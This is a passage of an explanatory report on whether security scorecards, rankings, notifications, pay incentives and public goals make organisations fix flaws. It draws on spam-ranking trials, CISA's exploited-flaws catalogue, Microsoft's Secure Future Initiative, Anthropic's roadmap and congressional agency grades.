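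No treatment reliably beat the control group. Brazilian operators on the public mailing list fixed the problem 10 per cent more often than the control group, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). But the researchers made 12 such comparisons, and if the treatments did nothing, at least one of 12 independent comparisons would reach significance around 46 per cent of the time. Operators who were told about the 75 per cent did slightly worse than the control group, which Lone and colleagues attribute to differences between the samples. With only 125 to 218 operators in each group, however, the trial could have missed a gain of a few per cent.

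This trial also shows why such studies need a control group. An earlier study without one reported that notifications raised repair rates for the same problem by about 50 per cent. Lone and colleagues found repairs in every group, including the one that was not notified, and suggest that the earlier study had credited its emails with repairs that would have happened anyway.

The effort required probably explains much of the difference between the studies. A hosting company can delete a file in minutes, but changing routers takes planning and could disrupt customers. A survey after the trial showed that the messages had mostly reached the right staff, and about half of those who answered said they planned to make the change. Staff blamed a lack of time and technical expertise, and another chart of the flaw would not have given them more time.

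Incentives also matter. False sender addresses mostly hurt other networks, so the operator pays for a repair that benefits others. Hosting providers can be in a similar position. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that most providers thought their infrastructure could withstand malicious activity on customers' sites, and that many did not watch closely for abuse or insist on repairs.

Repair rates are higher under stronger pressure. Lone and colleagues cite a study in which internet providers quarantined customers with vulnerable devices, and about 87 per cent of those customers fixed the problem, even though they could easily leave quarantine without doing so. Lone and colleagues also cite a campaign on privacy violations in which 76.3 per cent of websites complied after a posted letter, against 33.9 per cent after an email.

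In 2018, another campaign added a page where teams could compare their progress. Researchers linked to it when they wrote to 168 national response teams about a weakness that let outsiders change the records that direct internet traffic. According to *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024), the whole series of campaigns led to repairs on 98 per cent of vulnerable domains and 54 per cent of vulnerable nameservers, the computers that hold those records. Repairs sped up after the second round of messages, but every team got the same link, so it is unclear how much the comparison contributed.

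### Publishing the rankings

Andrew Whinston, John Quarterman and their colleagues used spam data to test peer comparison and public exposure. Infected computers send most spam, so a company that sends a lot of it probably has weak security. Outsiders can measure the amount without the company's cooperation. The researchers published company spam rankings on a website, SpamRankings.net.

*Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2013) describes a first experiment on 1,718 networks in eight countries. Every month the researchers published the worst spammers in the United States, Canada, Belgium and Turkey, and kept the same information private for four matched countries. Networks in the countries with public lists reduced their spam by about 16 per cent relative to the others. But the researchers chose the countries, and there were only eight,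 so a police operation or a new law in one or two could have produced some of that difference.

They also found a drawback to rankings. The more spam a country's top spammer sent, the less likely other organisations were to reduce theirs. A team that sees a terrible score at the bottom of a leaderboard may decide that its own mediocre score is good enough.

*Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reports the second experiment, which was larger and randomised. It divided 7,919 American organisations into three equal groups. The first group received no emails. Organisations in the second received private emails in January and March 2014 with their spam volume, their rank within their industry and the internet addresses that the spam came from. Those in the third received similar emails with a notice that anyone could look up their results on the website.

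Over the following six months, neither kind of email significantly reduced spam across all organisations. The researchers then split the organisations by how much spam they had sent before. Among the quarter that had sent the most, organisations on the public website sent about 25 per cent less than comparable organisations in the control group. The working paper's text puts their volume at only about 30 per cent of the control group's, which does not match its table. *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, a university article by Brooks about the experiment, gives the reduction as a third.

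Brooks also writes that private reports had no effect, which is true over six months. In February and April, the months right after the emails, the biggest spammers in the private group sent roughly 13 to 16 per cent less spam than the control group. This difference was statistically significant in some versions of the analysis but not in others, so private reports may have helped briefly.

The result for the top quarter needs some caution because it comes from a subgroup, although the researchers had predicted that large spammers would respond most. The estimates for other organisations were mixed. Just below the top quarter, the table implies that publicly listed organisations sent about 15 per cent more spam than the control group, which may well be chance. The journal version, *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016),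 again found a significant reduction only among the large spammers.

The experiment separates public exposure from private information, but it cannot isolate the effect of ranking because both groups received a ranking. The website had only 2,370 visitors, and 79 per cent of them came by direct links, which the researchers took to mean links in their own emails. Companies seem to have reacted to the possibility that customers would visit the site rather than to actual visits.

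A later experiment in Asia gave a less clear result. In *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues told half of 1,262 firms in six countries and regions their security score and rank, by email and on websites. Spam fell significantly in one of the data sources, but the number of phishing sites (fake pages that steal passwords) on the firms' systems did not fall significantly overall. Both should have fallen if firms had improved their security generally, so some may have dealt only with the symptom that was easier to remove.

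Peer pressure can also work without a ranking. In *Peer(ing) Pressure*, Collier and Clayton (2024) describe a campaign against false sender addresses, the problem that Lone and colleagues' emails failed to solve. Collier and Clayton call the campaign a rare success after more than thirty years and credit key people in the network engineering community with getting others to act. This is a case study, not a trial, but it suggests that who applies the pressure matters as much as whether people can see a comparison.

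### The US catalogue of exploited flaws

Since 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian US government networks, has published the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Federal agencies have to fix each flaw on it by a deadline. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the deadlines, attackers have used fewer than 4 per cent of all known flaws, but they use 42 per cent of that group on the day of disclosure and 75 per cent within 28 days. An agency that fixes the catalogued flaws first can safely leave many other repairs until later.

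The catalogue combines three of the mechanisms by publicly listing the flaws that matter, setting deadlines for agencies to fix them, and requiring agencies to report their progress to CISA. Agencies faced no penalties for missing the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, so any effect came from visibility and authority.

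Organisations fix flaws sooner when they are listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. The Record reports data from Bitsight, a security scanning company, showing that the median listed flaw took 174 days to fix. That was 3.5 times as fast as the median unlisted flaw, which implies around 600 days for unlisted flaws. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* breaks down the same data by severity. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, but there was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

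According to SC Media, a CISA official told Congress that federal agencies had fixed listed internet-facing flaws 36 days sooner than others and reduced their exposure by 79 per cent.

None of this shows how much the catalogue itself affected patching. A flaw gets onto the list only if attackers have used it and a remedy exists, so the comparison group includes flaws that nobody could yet patch. News coverage and warnings from software makers also follow an attack, whether or not CISA lists the flaw. A better test would follow the same flaws at agencies that have to meet the deadlines and at companies that don't, before and after each listing.

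Even a good list does not give organisations more capacity to fix flaws. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites Verizon's annual security report, which found that organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Over the same period, the security company Qualys counted about 527 million cases of listed flaws on its customers' systems, up 78 per cent from about 296 million. If Verizon's percentages applied to those cases, organisations would have fixed about 137 million in 2025, up from 112 million the year before, but the number left unfixed would still have grown.

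In June 2026 CISA replaced a single priority list with finer rules. Agencies should now also consider whether a system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much damage it would do, and should defer lower-risk repairs (CISA, 2026). Telling teams which repairs can wait may be as useful as giving them a list of urgent ones.

### Teams at Riot Games

The best-known comparison of teams within one company comes from Riot Games, the maker of *League of Legends*. Koen Hendrix, a security manager there, sorted all 80 development teams into four levels by how much they thought about security, from rarely discussing it (level 1) to making it part of everyday work (level 4). He compared the levels using data from Riot's 2017 bug bounty. tl;dr sec's *(in)Secure Development* gives the results relative to level 1.

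| Level | Time to fix high-risk flaws | Average cost of a bug | Severity in internal reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% shorter | 20% lower | 30% lower |
| 3 | 55% shorter | 35% lower | 35% lower |
| 4 | 70% shorter | 45% lower | 42% lower |

If a level 1 team took 100 days to fix a high-risk flaw, a level 4 team would take 30. Higher-level teams consistently fixed flaws faster, but this is a correlation, and the way teams were graded partly produced it. The security team based the levels on its dealings with each team, including bug bounty reports and security reviews, so a team that answered reports quickly was likely to get a higher level.

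The teams differed in other ways too. Many at level 1 worked in small offices or were outsourced, and many at level 4 worked on logins or payments, where mistakes have serious consequences and managers are likely to be careful. Nothing in the account suggests that teams saw their levels, so the data cannot show whether seeing them changes behaviour. Riot's remedy was to have teams spend two or three minutes per planned feature discussing how someone could abuse it and how to prevent that. This is closer to instruction than to showing teams a score, and the account gives no figures for its effect.

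### What research on feedback adds

Psychologists have studied feedback on performance for much longer than security researchers have. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis, *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, combined 607 results covering 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a group to about the 66th percentile. But performance got worse in more than a third of cases.

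Some of those negative results must be noise, since the average result rested on only about 39 observations. If feedback always had a true effect of 0.41, roughly one in ten studies of that size would come out negative. The actual share was a third, so some feedback probably did harm.

Kluger and DeNisi's explanation was that feedback helps when it directs people's attention to the task and how to do it better, and helps less when it makes them think about themselves, for example by threatening their self-esteem. By this account, a page listing three servers to patch should work better than a red badge marking a team as one of the worst in the company.

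Later research broadly supports this. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie's 2020 meta-analysis of feedback in education found a similar average effect of 0.48, and larger effects when the feedback contained more information about the task. The closest parallel to a scorecard is in medicine, where hospitals and clinics show staff how often they follow recommended practice. A 2012 Cochrane review by Noah Ivers and colleagues covered 140 randomised trials of such feedback. Compliance with recommended practice typically rose by 4.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.5 to 16 points.

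Feedback to medical staff worked best when their performance had been poor to start with, when a supervisor or colleague gave it, when it was repeated, and when it included a target and a plan of action. The benefit for poor performers fits the spam experiment, in which only the worst offenders clearly improved. Doctors and software engineers do different work, but both are busy professionals who receive figures about their own work from their employer. A security team can probably expect a gain of only a few points from a dashboard.

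### From whole organisations to teams in one

An internal scorecard has advantages over an email from a stranger. The sender works for the same employer, the system records who owns the flaw, and a manager can postpone other work to make time for a repair. The last matters most because lack of time was one of the main obstacles for the network operators Lone and colleagues studied. The weak results for emails are a fair guide to what happens when a company sends its teams a list of flaws and changes nothing else, but they don't show that scorecards fail.

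The findings on public rankings carry over less well. A company's name on a spam list may worry its customers, but only colleagues see a team's name on an internal leaderboard. Their opinion could matter more to an engineer than a stranger's, or engineers could stop looking after a month. The experiments were too short, and involved too few messages, to show the effect of a page that updates every night. The catalogue's lesson about capacity should carry over best, since a team with twice as many urgent flaws and the same number of engineers has the same problem as an agency.

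None of these studies covers an AI developer, and two features of AI companies make the results harder to apply. Many of the companies' most important indicators, such as access to model weights, involve only one or two teams, so there are no peers to rank those teams against. AI agents also do a growing share of the repair work, and while exact instructions clearly affect what an agent does, a ranking has no obvious effect.

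An AI developer could test its own scorecard without much extra work. The full five-group experiment would be hard to run, because detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share of teams that fix a flaw on time takes nearly 400 teams per group. A company with 80 teams could instead switch the scorecard on for ten more randomly chosen teams each month and compare them with the teams still waiting. Counting each team's repairs every month would give the company more data, although results from the same team are not independent. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (2019) shows that experiments inside one organisation are feasible. It compared written information about phishing, a simulated attack and a combination of the two among more than 10,000 employees of a Dutch ministry.

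The company would also need a measure that the scorecard cannot directly influence. Scanning the running systems for the flaws would be better than counting closed tickets, since teams that see a count of open tickets have a reason to close them. The company would have to scan the waiting teams' systems just as often.

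## What changes when security numbers affect pay or are made public?

Teams that see their security numbers often do little about them, so some organisations link security to pay or report on it publicly. Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review and a small part of its chief executive's bonus, and it publishes progress reports. Anthropic publishes security goals with dates. A committee of the US House of Representatives gave federal agencies letter grades for computer security for most of the 2000s. Nobody tested these measures in an experiment, and extra money and staff usually arrived at the same time, so the separate effect of pay or publicity is hard to isolate. But all three organisations have published several rounds of results, including some unfavourable ones.

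### Microsoft after the 2023 email theft

In the summer of 2023, hackers working for the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service and read the mail of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*.

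The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that studied major incidents, concluded in April 2024 that the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack "was preventable and should never have occurred". It also found that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul (Schneier on Security, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the board also criticised Microsoft for being insincere about what it knew. The board urged the company to publish its plans for reform.

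Microsoft had started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the review, and expanded it in May 2024. By then the company had also disclosed that Russian state hackers had read its executives' email and reached some of its source code. The initiative covers the whole company, and most of its published figures concern ordinary logins, networks and code. Very few concern AI models.

Microsoft tied security to pay in two ways. On 5 August 2024 its head of human resources, Kathleen Hogan, sent all staff a memo, published by GeekWire (2024), that added security as a third "core priority" in performance reviews. An employee's contribution to security would be "a key input" when managers recommended rewards, according to *Microsoft ties employee pay to security after IT outage* (Young, 2024). Hogan warned staff against treating the new priority as a "check-the-box compliance exercise",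 Verdict reported. The following month, the *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) announced that the senior leadership team's pay also depended on security performance.

For most employees, then, the link between security and pay depends on a manager's judgement, and Microsoft has not published how much weight managers give to security. Staff do seem to know that security is a priority. In a survey whose results came out in June 2026, 88 per cent answered favourably about prioritising security, one of the highest scores in LatestLY's *Microsoft HR Chief Amy Coleman Promises Greater Transparency Amid Employee Concerns*. In a separate survey about managers, the score for giving clear feedback fell four points to 79, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Workers Feel Better About Their Jobs But Worse About Their Managers* (2026). If managers give vague feedback, an employee may know that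 security counts without knowing what to do differently.

### How much of the chief executive's pay depends on security

The pay of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is much better documented. In 2024 he asked the board to reduce that year's cash bonus because of the attacks, and received $5.2 million instead of $10.66 million. His total pay still rose by more than 60 per cent to over $79 million, according to *Satya Nadella asked Microsoft to reduce his pay* (Pringle, 2024).

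The next year the board made security a permanent category in the bonus. The amounts below are calculated from the weights in Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), the document in which the company asks shareholders to vote on pay.

| Part of Nadella's target pay, year to June 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5m |
| Cash bonus for revenue and operating income | $5.25m |
| Cash bonus for security | $0.75m |
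| Cash bonus for products, customers and stakeholders | $0.75m |
| Cash bonus for culture | $0.75m |
| Shares, depending on revenue growth and shareholder return | $50m |

Security accounted for 1.25 per cent of the total, so a score of zero from the board would have cost Nadella $750,000. His voluntary pay cut in 2024 was more than seven times that. Growth in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and similar services determined 35 per cent of the share award, or $17.5 million at target, 23 times the amount tied to security.

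The board gave 140 out of 200 for security, which was worth $1.05 million. This was the lowest of the three operational performance marks, but still well above target. The reasons included the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers assigned to the initiative, progress in all six of its areas, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Most of these describe effort, and none is a count of breaches or a result from a simulated attack.

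An incentive this small probably matters more as a signal to the rest of the company than as money, and it competes with other signals. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, October 2026) reported that Nadella's pay had dipped to $90.6 million and that weaker Xbox revenue had reduced his cash bonus. Microsoft has also replaced the senior leadership team, whose pay it had linked to security, with a smaller group, and IBTimes UK reported that Nadella personally reviews AI performance metrics every week. In November the Azure division announced extra shares for its highest-rated staff, according to Mint's *Microsoft overhauls Azure compensation model*. Bigger rewards for a high rating make every factor in the rating matter more, so the effect on security depends on how Azure's managers weigh it against faster growth.

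### Twenty-eight objectives

Microsoft divides the initiative into six areas: logins and secrets, the isolation of production systems, networks, the systems engineers use to build software, the detection of threats, and response and repair. It set 28 objectives across these areas and sorts them in each progress report by how far along they are.

| Progress report | At target | Nearing completion | Significant progress | Others |
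|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | None reported | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| November 2025 | None reported | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| July 2026 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 10, if the total is still 28 |

The number of objectives with at least significant progress rose from 16 to 17 to 18 in fifteen months, a small increase for what Microsoft calls the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. The count may understate progress because the categories are broad, and an objective could go from a third done to two-thirds done without changing category. Microsoft also decides where the boundaries lie.

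In April 2025, Microsoft reported that 92 per cent of employees' productivity accounts used phishing-resistant logins. By July 2026, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), such logins protected 99.97 per cent of "user/device pairs". Counting pairs may well be the better method, because one person can have a protected laptop and an unprotected phone. But because the unit changed, the two figures can't be compared directly.

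The repair figures changed in a less helpful way. In April 2025 Microsoft reported dealing with 73 per cent of cloud flaws within a newly shortened time limit, after widening the programme to cover more products. The July 2026 summary gives only the number of repairs, with more than 550,000 serious open-source flaws fixed and about 3 million flaws in containers (packaged programs) patched every month. Without the number of flaws still open, a reader can't tell whether repairs are keeping up.

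Other figures measure planning rather than completed work. Microsoft wanted to label its internet addresses so that it could separate parts of its network. By April 2025, 93 per cent of its services had a plan for this, but it had labelled only 20 per cent of the addresses, according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*. Microsoft deserves credit for publishing both numbers.

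Outside critics have questioned Microsoft's motives more than the accuracy of its figures. SecurityWeek quoted the security expert Alex Stamos on the company's "dangerous addition to security revenue", and objected that Microsoft used its own security problems to sell customers more expensive licences. Senator Ron Wyden made a similar complaint in September 2025, almost two years into the initiative, comparing Microsoft to an arsonist who sells firefighting services when he asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company's security.

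Another problem is that the progress figures have been Microsoft's own since January 2025, when the government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The company says it verifies every metric before publication, partly so that engineers can trust the reports to describe their work fairly. But outsiders can't tell from this internal verification whether Microsoft chose the right things to count.

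### Getting green and staying green

Microsoft's security leaders distinguish "getting green" from "staying green", green being the dashboard colour for a requirement that a team has met. According to *Operationalizing security*, Microsoft's summary of an interview with them, cleaning up old configurations and unused tenants (separate customer-style areas of its cloud) is difficult, but stopping the same risks from quietly coming back is harder.

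A hypothetical company with 5,000 services gets all of them to meet a requirement. It then launches 50 new services a week, and one in ten lacks the required setting. After a year, the company has 7,600 services, of which 260 fail, and coverage has fallen to 96.6 per cent even though no one has undone any repairs. Another clean-up would return the dashboard to green for a while, but keeping it green would take a check that stops teams from creating services without the setting.

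Microsoft has built some checks of the second kind. By April 2025 it had removed 6.3 million tenants and was automatically registering each new one in its emergency response system. For the pipelines that turn code into running software, it enforces a complete inventory when someone creates a pipeline and confirms the result within 24 hours.

The difference between reaching a requirement and continuing to meet it matters more when pay depends on the numbers. In an annual review, a team that rose from 60 to 100 per cent has a more impressive chart than a team that stayed at 100 all year, even though staying at 100 may have taken more care. A company could instead reward the share of services that met a requirement on every day of the year. A team that let a service lapse in March and repaired it just before a December review would then get no credit for that service.

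Microsoft also tracks how its engineers feel about security. Its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) records a nine-point rise in this score between February 2024 and November 2025. Microsoft's leaders treat the score as an early sign of whether staff will keep a control or work around it. That seems reasonable, though some employees may give the answers they think they should, since the company grades them on security.

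### Paying for the part of a job that is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains how a bonus can do harm even when it rewards something useful.

In their model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Suppose an engineer puts effort *t*₁ into patching known flaws, which the employer can count, and effort *t*₂ into reviewing the security of new designs, which it can't. The employer pays a bonus of α for each unit of patching and nothing extra for reviews. Even without a bonus, the engineer does some of both, out of professional pride or because some work is more pleasant than none, and stops when the burden of more effort outweighs the benefit.

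Patching and reviewing compete for the same hours, so doing more of one makes the other harder to fit in. As a made-up example, suppose the engineer's net burden of effort is ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + ½*t*₁*t*₂ − 3(*t*₁ + *t*₂), where the third term makes the tasks compete and the last is the pleasure of doing the work. The engineer then chooses as follows.

| Bonus per unit of patching | Patching | Design reviews | Total effort |
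|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

At the highest bonus, the engineer works 50% harder and the patch count triples, but design reviews stop, which a manager would not see on the dashboard.

Each extra unit of patching in this example costs half a unit of reviews. The bonus is therefore worth paying only if a unit of patching is worth more than half a unit of reviews to the company. Holmström and Milgrom's general formula for the best bonus, when the employer cannot measure the second task at all, is:

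α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more work on each task. *C*₁₂ is how much harder work on one task makes the other, and *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the employee does more of it. *r* is how much the employee dislikes risk, and σ² is the amount of random noise in the measurement. In the example, if both tasks are worth 2 per unit and the measurement is perfect, the best bonus is (2 − 2 × ½)/1 = 1. If the tasks didn't compete, it would be 2. Noise lowers the best bonus further, because it makes the employee's pay depend on luck.

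In a more extreme case, the employee finds the two tasks interchangeable and the employer needs both. Any bonus for the measurable task then pulls all effort away from the other, so the best bonus is zero. Holmström and Milgrom use this result to explain why so many people get a fixed salary even when part of their output is easy to count. A company could also split the work, giving one group targets for patches and another a fixed salary for design reviews, so that no one has to choose between the two.

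The model provides arguments both for and against what Microsoft did. Revenue growth is easier to measure than security, so a share award that depends on revenue should draw executives' attention away from security. A security bonus counteracts this, but only weakly, because it makes up 1.25 per cent of target pay and the share award makes up more than 80 per cent. The model implies that Microsoft could also have lowered the rewards for growth, which is a more expensive way to show that security comes first.

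The same logic favours basing security pay on the judgement of a manager or board rather than a formula. If Microsoft had paid employees by the percentage of protected logins, they would have had a reason to neglect work that wasn't measured by a percentage. Judgement avoids that problem but makes it easy to give nearly everyone a good mark. The model predicts only the direction of the effect. How much effort a bonus would shift depends on how burdensome security engineers find the work, which nobody has measured.

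### Anthropic's public deadlines

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap relies on making goals public. The first goals, set in February 2026, cover security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and policy. Anthropic believes that an earlier policy worked as a "forcing function" for its ASL-3 protections, and hopes that public deadlines will have the same effect on departments that don't share a manager. It also hopes that competitors will publish similar goals that it can learn from.

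The company stated in advance how confident it was about several goals. It keeps old versions of each goal and a dated log of changes. The log had 12 entries by October 2026, one of which only corrects a mistyped date. The table combines the log with Anthropic's archive of old goals.

| Goal | First target date | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
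| Choose and start one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Logged as complete on 2 April, with two projects |
| First phase of a highly isolated work environment | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype that ties a model's outputs to its weights | 30 September 2026 | None given | "Broadly achieved" on time, under a new name |
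| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None given | Logged as complete on 8 July; two new goals replaced it |
| Keep training in line with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Moderate; high for some parts | Reworded in July, retired in October |
| Automated red team that outperforms the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished on 6 October |

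The red-teaming goal is the clearest success because it was a research problem with an uncertain outcome and Anthropic finished it 87 days early. However, the company also set the test and judged the result. The two goals it was highly confident about were to write a report and to choose some projects, and meeting those on time shows little beyond good organisation.

When Anthropic postponed the isolated environment in May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The delayed project seems to have changed the company's mind, which is a reason to keep goals even when their outcome looks doubtful. However, the original plan also included matching physical security, which Anthropic mostly left out in favour of other work.

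Small changes of wording also matter. In February Anthropic promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of any relevant internal update. In July it changed the starting point to the deployment of a model trained on the new version, and described this as a clarification. If staff revised the document on 1 March and released a model trained on it on 1 June, the deadline would move from 30 May to 30 August. There may be good reasons for the looser deadline, since a draft that no model has learned from affects nobody. Anthropic also renamed its project to tie outputs to weights from "provable inference" to "inference verification", explaining that the old name suggested a narrower approach than necessary. The new name also covers methods that give high assurance but fall short of proof.

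Anthropic came closest to missing its constitution goal. It had promised to check a sample of its training data regularly, but stopped doing so routinely after finding nothing that its existing reviews hadn't already caught. It also admitted testing its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the goal while it considers which goals work best.

Critics of voluntary safety policies say that a goal isn't a commitment, because a company that can rewrite its own goals hasn't promised anything. Anthropic partly concedes this by openly calling its roadmap "subject to change". But it says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't carry it out, and that it will publish each change. The first part is hard to check, because when a company drops work "in favour of other work", outsiders can't see whether it could have done both with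 more effort. Anthropic has done fairly well on the second part, since the log and the archive are detailed enough for a stranger to find the looser deadline and the missing physical controls.

Public goals also seem to be only one of the ways Anthropic gets work done. After the report on customer data, it started a major project to improve its practices but set no public deadline, because it judged that other internal processes would keep the work moving. That fits the idea that publicity helps most where no single manager is responsible.

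The dates may matter more than the missed details. Anthropic thinks it's plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in sensitive fields as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the target for its broadest security goal is July 2027.

### Letter grades for federal agencies

Congress has much more experience with public security scores than any AI developer has. A House subcommittee issued its first computer security report card in 2000. After the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) of 2002, the grades drew on reports that the law required from agencies and their inspectors general. The government's overall grade was D− in 2000 and F in 2001 and 2002, then rose to D in 2003, D+ in 2004 and 2005, C− in 2006 and C in 2007.

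Federal agencies earned points for having an inventory of their systems, training staff, testing their plans, and certifying and accrediting systems, which meant documenting the controls and getting an official to accept the remaining risk. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, was a persistent critic who argued that agencies were paying for reports about security with money they should have spent on improving it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made a milder criticism in *Concerted Effort Needed to Improve Federal Performance Measures* (2009). It found that the required measures mostly covered whether agencies had applied controls, and seldom how well the controls worked.

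Agencies reported more incidents as their grades improved, from 5,503 in the 2006 fiscal year to 16,843 in 2008. Some of this increase must come from better detection and reporting, which the law encouraged, so it doesn't prove that security got worse, though the higher grades aren't evidence that it improved.

In 2008 the State Department began an alternative, continuously scoring the computers at each embassy and office and assigning letter grades that local administrators could see and improve. The department reported that measured risk fell by almost 90 per cent in the first year, a far bigger change than anything on the public report cards. Administrators achieved this by patching machines. The department's figure has no comparison group, however, and the Government Accountability Office later found that the system covered Windows computers but not other equipment on the network.

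In November 2015 the House oversight committee started a second series of scorecards, named after the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA) of 2014. These grade 24 agencies on how they manage technology in general. On the first scorecard, two agencies got a B, five a C, fourteen a D and three an F. In August 2020 all 24 passed for the first time, with a C or better.

These grades carried no financial penalty, but members of Congress held regular hearings at which they asked officials to explain themselves. The steady improvement suggests that this was enough to get agencies to do what the scorecard counted. It counted closing data centres and cutting spending on duplicate software, and in 2018 it added cybersecurity as one category among several. Four months after every agency had passed, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had been inside at least nine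 of them through compromised SolarWinds software. A member of the public who saw a row of passing grades could easily have mistaken the overall grade for a measure of security.

The committee did try to reward honesty. In one category, agencies got a better grade for rating more of their own technology projects as risky, on the theory that officials had been hiding problems. Critics pointed out that this gave agencies a reason to call sound projects risky. In 2022 the committee dropped the category for data-centre closures because every agency had an A in it by then, and several overall grades fell even though the agencies' performance had not worsened. Dropping a category that no longer separated agencies was sensible, but a public series should also report grades under the old rules for a year so that readers don't mistake a rule change for a decline in performance.

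### What publication tells attackers

Anthropic says it redacts its public roadmap mainly to protect sensitive intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. The second reason is stronger for some facts than for others.

Publishing a percentage usually helps an attacker very little. Microsoft's July 2026 figures imply that 17 per cent of its software pipelines could still fetch code from unapproved sources. An attacker learns from this only that the weakness exists somewhere in a huge company, which they could already have guessed. A list of those pipelines would be very valuable to them. The risk grows as the group being measured gets smaller. If a company reports that 95 per cent of its 40 weight-storage systems have a control, then two lack it, and an employee could probably work out which two.

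Published target dates can also reveal weaknesses. Anthropic's new goals for data-centre security have a target of July 2027. A careful reader could conclude that the company saw weaknesses there and might take until then to fix them. Intelligence services would probably have looked at new data centres anyway, and amateurs couldn't use the hint, so publishing the date is likely to do little harm. It would do more harm if the goal named the missing control.

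Redaction hides embarrassing facts as effectively as dangerous ones, and outsiders can't tell which they are missing. The redacted caveats in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are one example. The company's roadmap presents a similar problem, because the company aims to finish only "a strong majority" of its list of security improvements. If it completed 32 of 40, it could fairly announce success, but the eight left undone might leave the openings an attacker would need.

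Full-time staff and the board can read the unredacted roadmap. It works as a forcing function only if they can, because people can't coordinate on a goal they aren't allowed to read. But this access also shows the company's planned improvements to every potential insider thief. The risk is smaller if the roadmap describes projects and leaves out the flaws that prompted them. A company can restrict details of those flaws to a few people, as GitHub does.

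A company could reduce the conflict by releasing last year's full list once it had fixed the problems on it. Readers could then check old claims against details that no longer help anyone break in. To prove that it hadn't edited the list, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of it on the day it set the goals. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if the document does.

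A company can also let an outsider read the secret version and publish their conclusions. The Cyber Safety Review Board did roughly that with Microsoft. It concluded that the company's culture needed an overhaul, which was blunter than anything in Microsoft's own progress reports. In the roadmap, Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support independent evaluators working inside AI companies, including who pays them and what they may see. Who pays matters because evaluators on the company's payroll have a multitask problem too, since the company can easily see whether they are pleasant to work with but the public can't easily see what they missed.

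## Can a company score well and still be insecure?

A company can publish accurate security numbers, let outsiders check them and still be easy to break into. The numbers may cover systems that attackers have no interest in, or count events too rare to learn much from.

### Eight quarters without a breach

Suppose a security chief tells the board that the company has had no known breach for eight quarters, and a director asks how high the risk could still be. If *p* is the chance of a breach in any one quarter, and the quarters are independent, the chance of eight clean quarters in a row is (1 − *p*)^8. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the value of *p* at which such a record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

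*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

At 95 per cent confidence, the record is therefore compatible with a breach risk of up to about 31 per cent a quarter, or 78 per cent a year. The true risk may be far lower, but the record rules out only risks above that level, and the board probably already assumed its risk was lower than that.

The calculation also assumes that the company notices every breach. If it has only an even chance of noticing, the limit doubles.

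| Quarters without a known breach | Upper limit on quarterly risk, every breach noticed | Upper limit, half of breaches noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | No limit |
| 8 | 31% | 62% |
| 20 | 14% | 28% |
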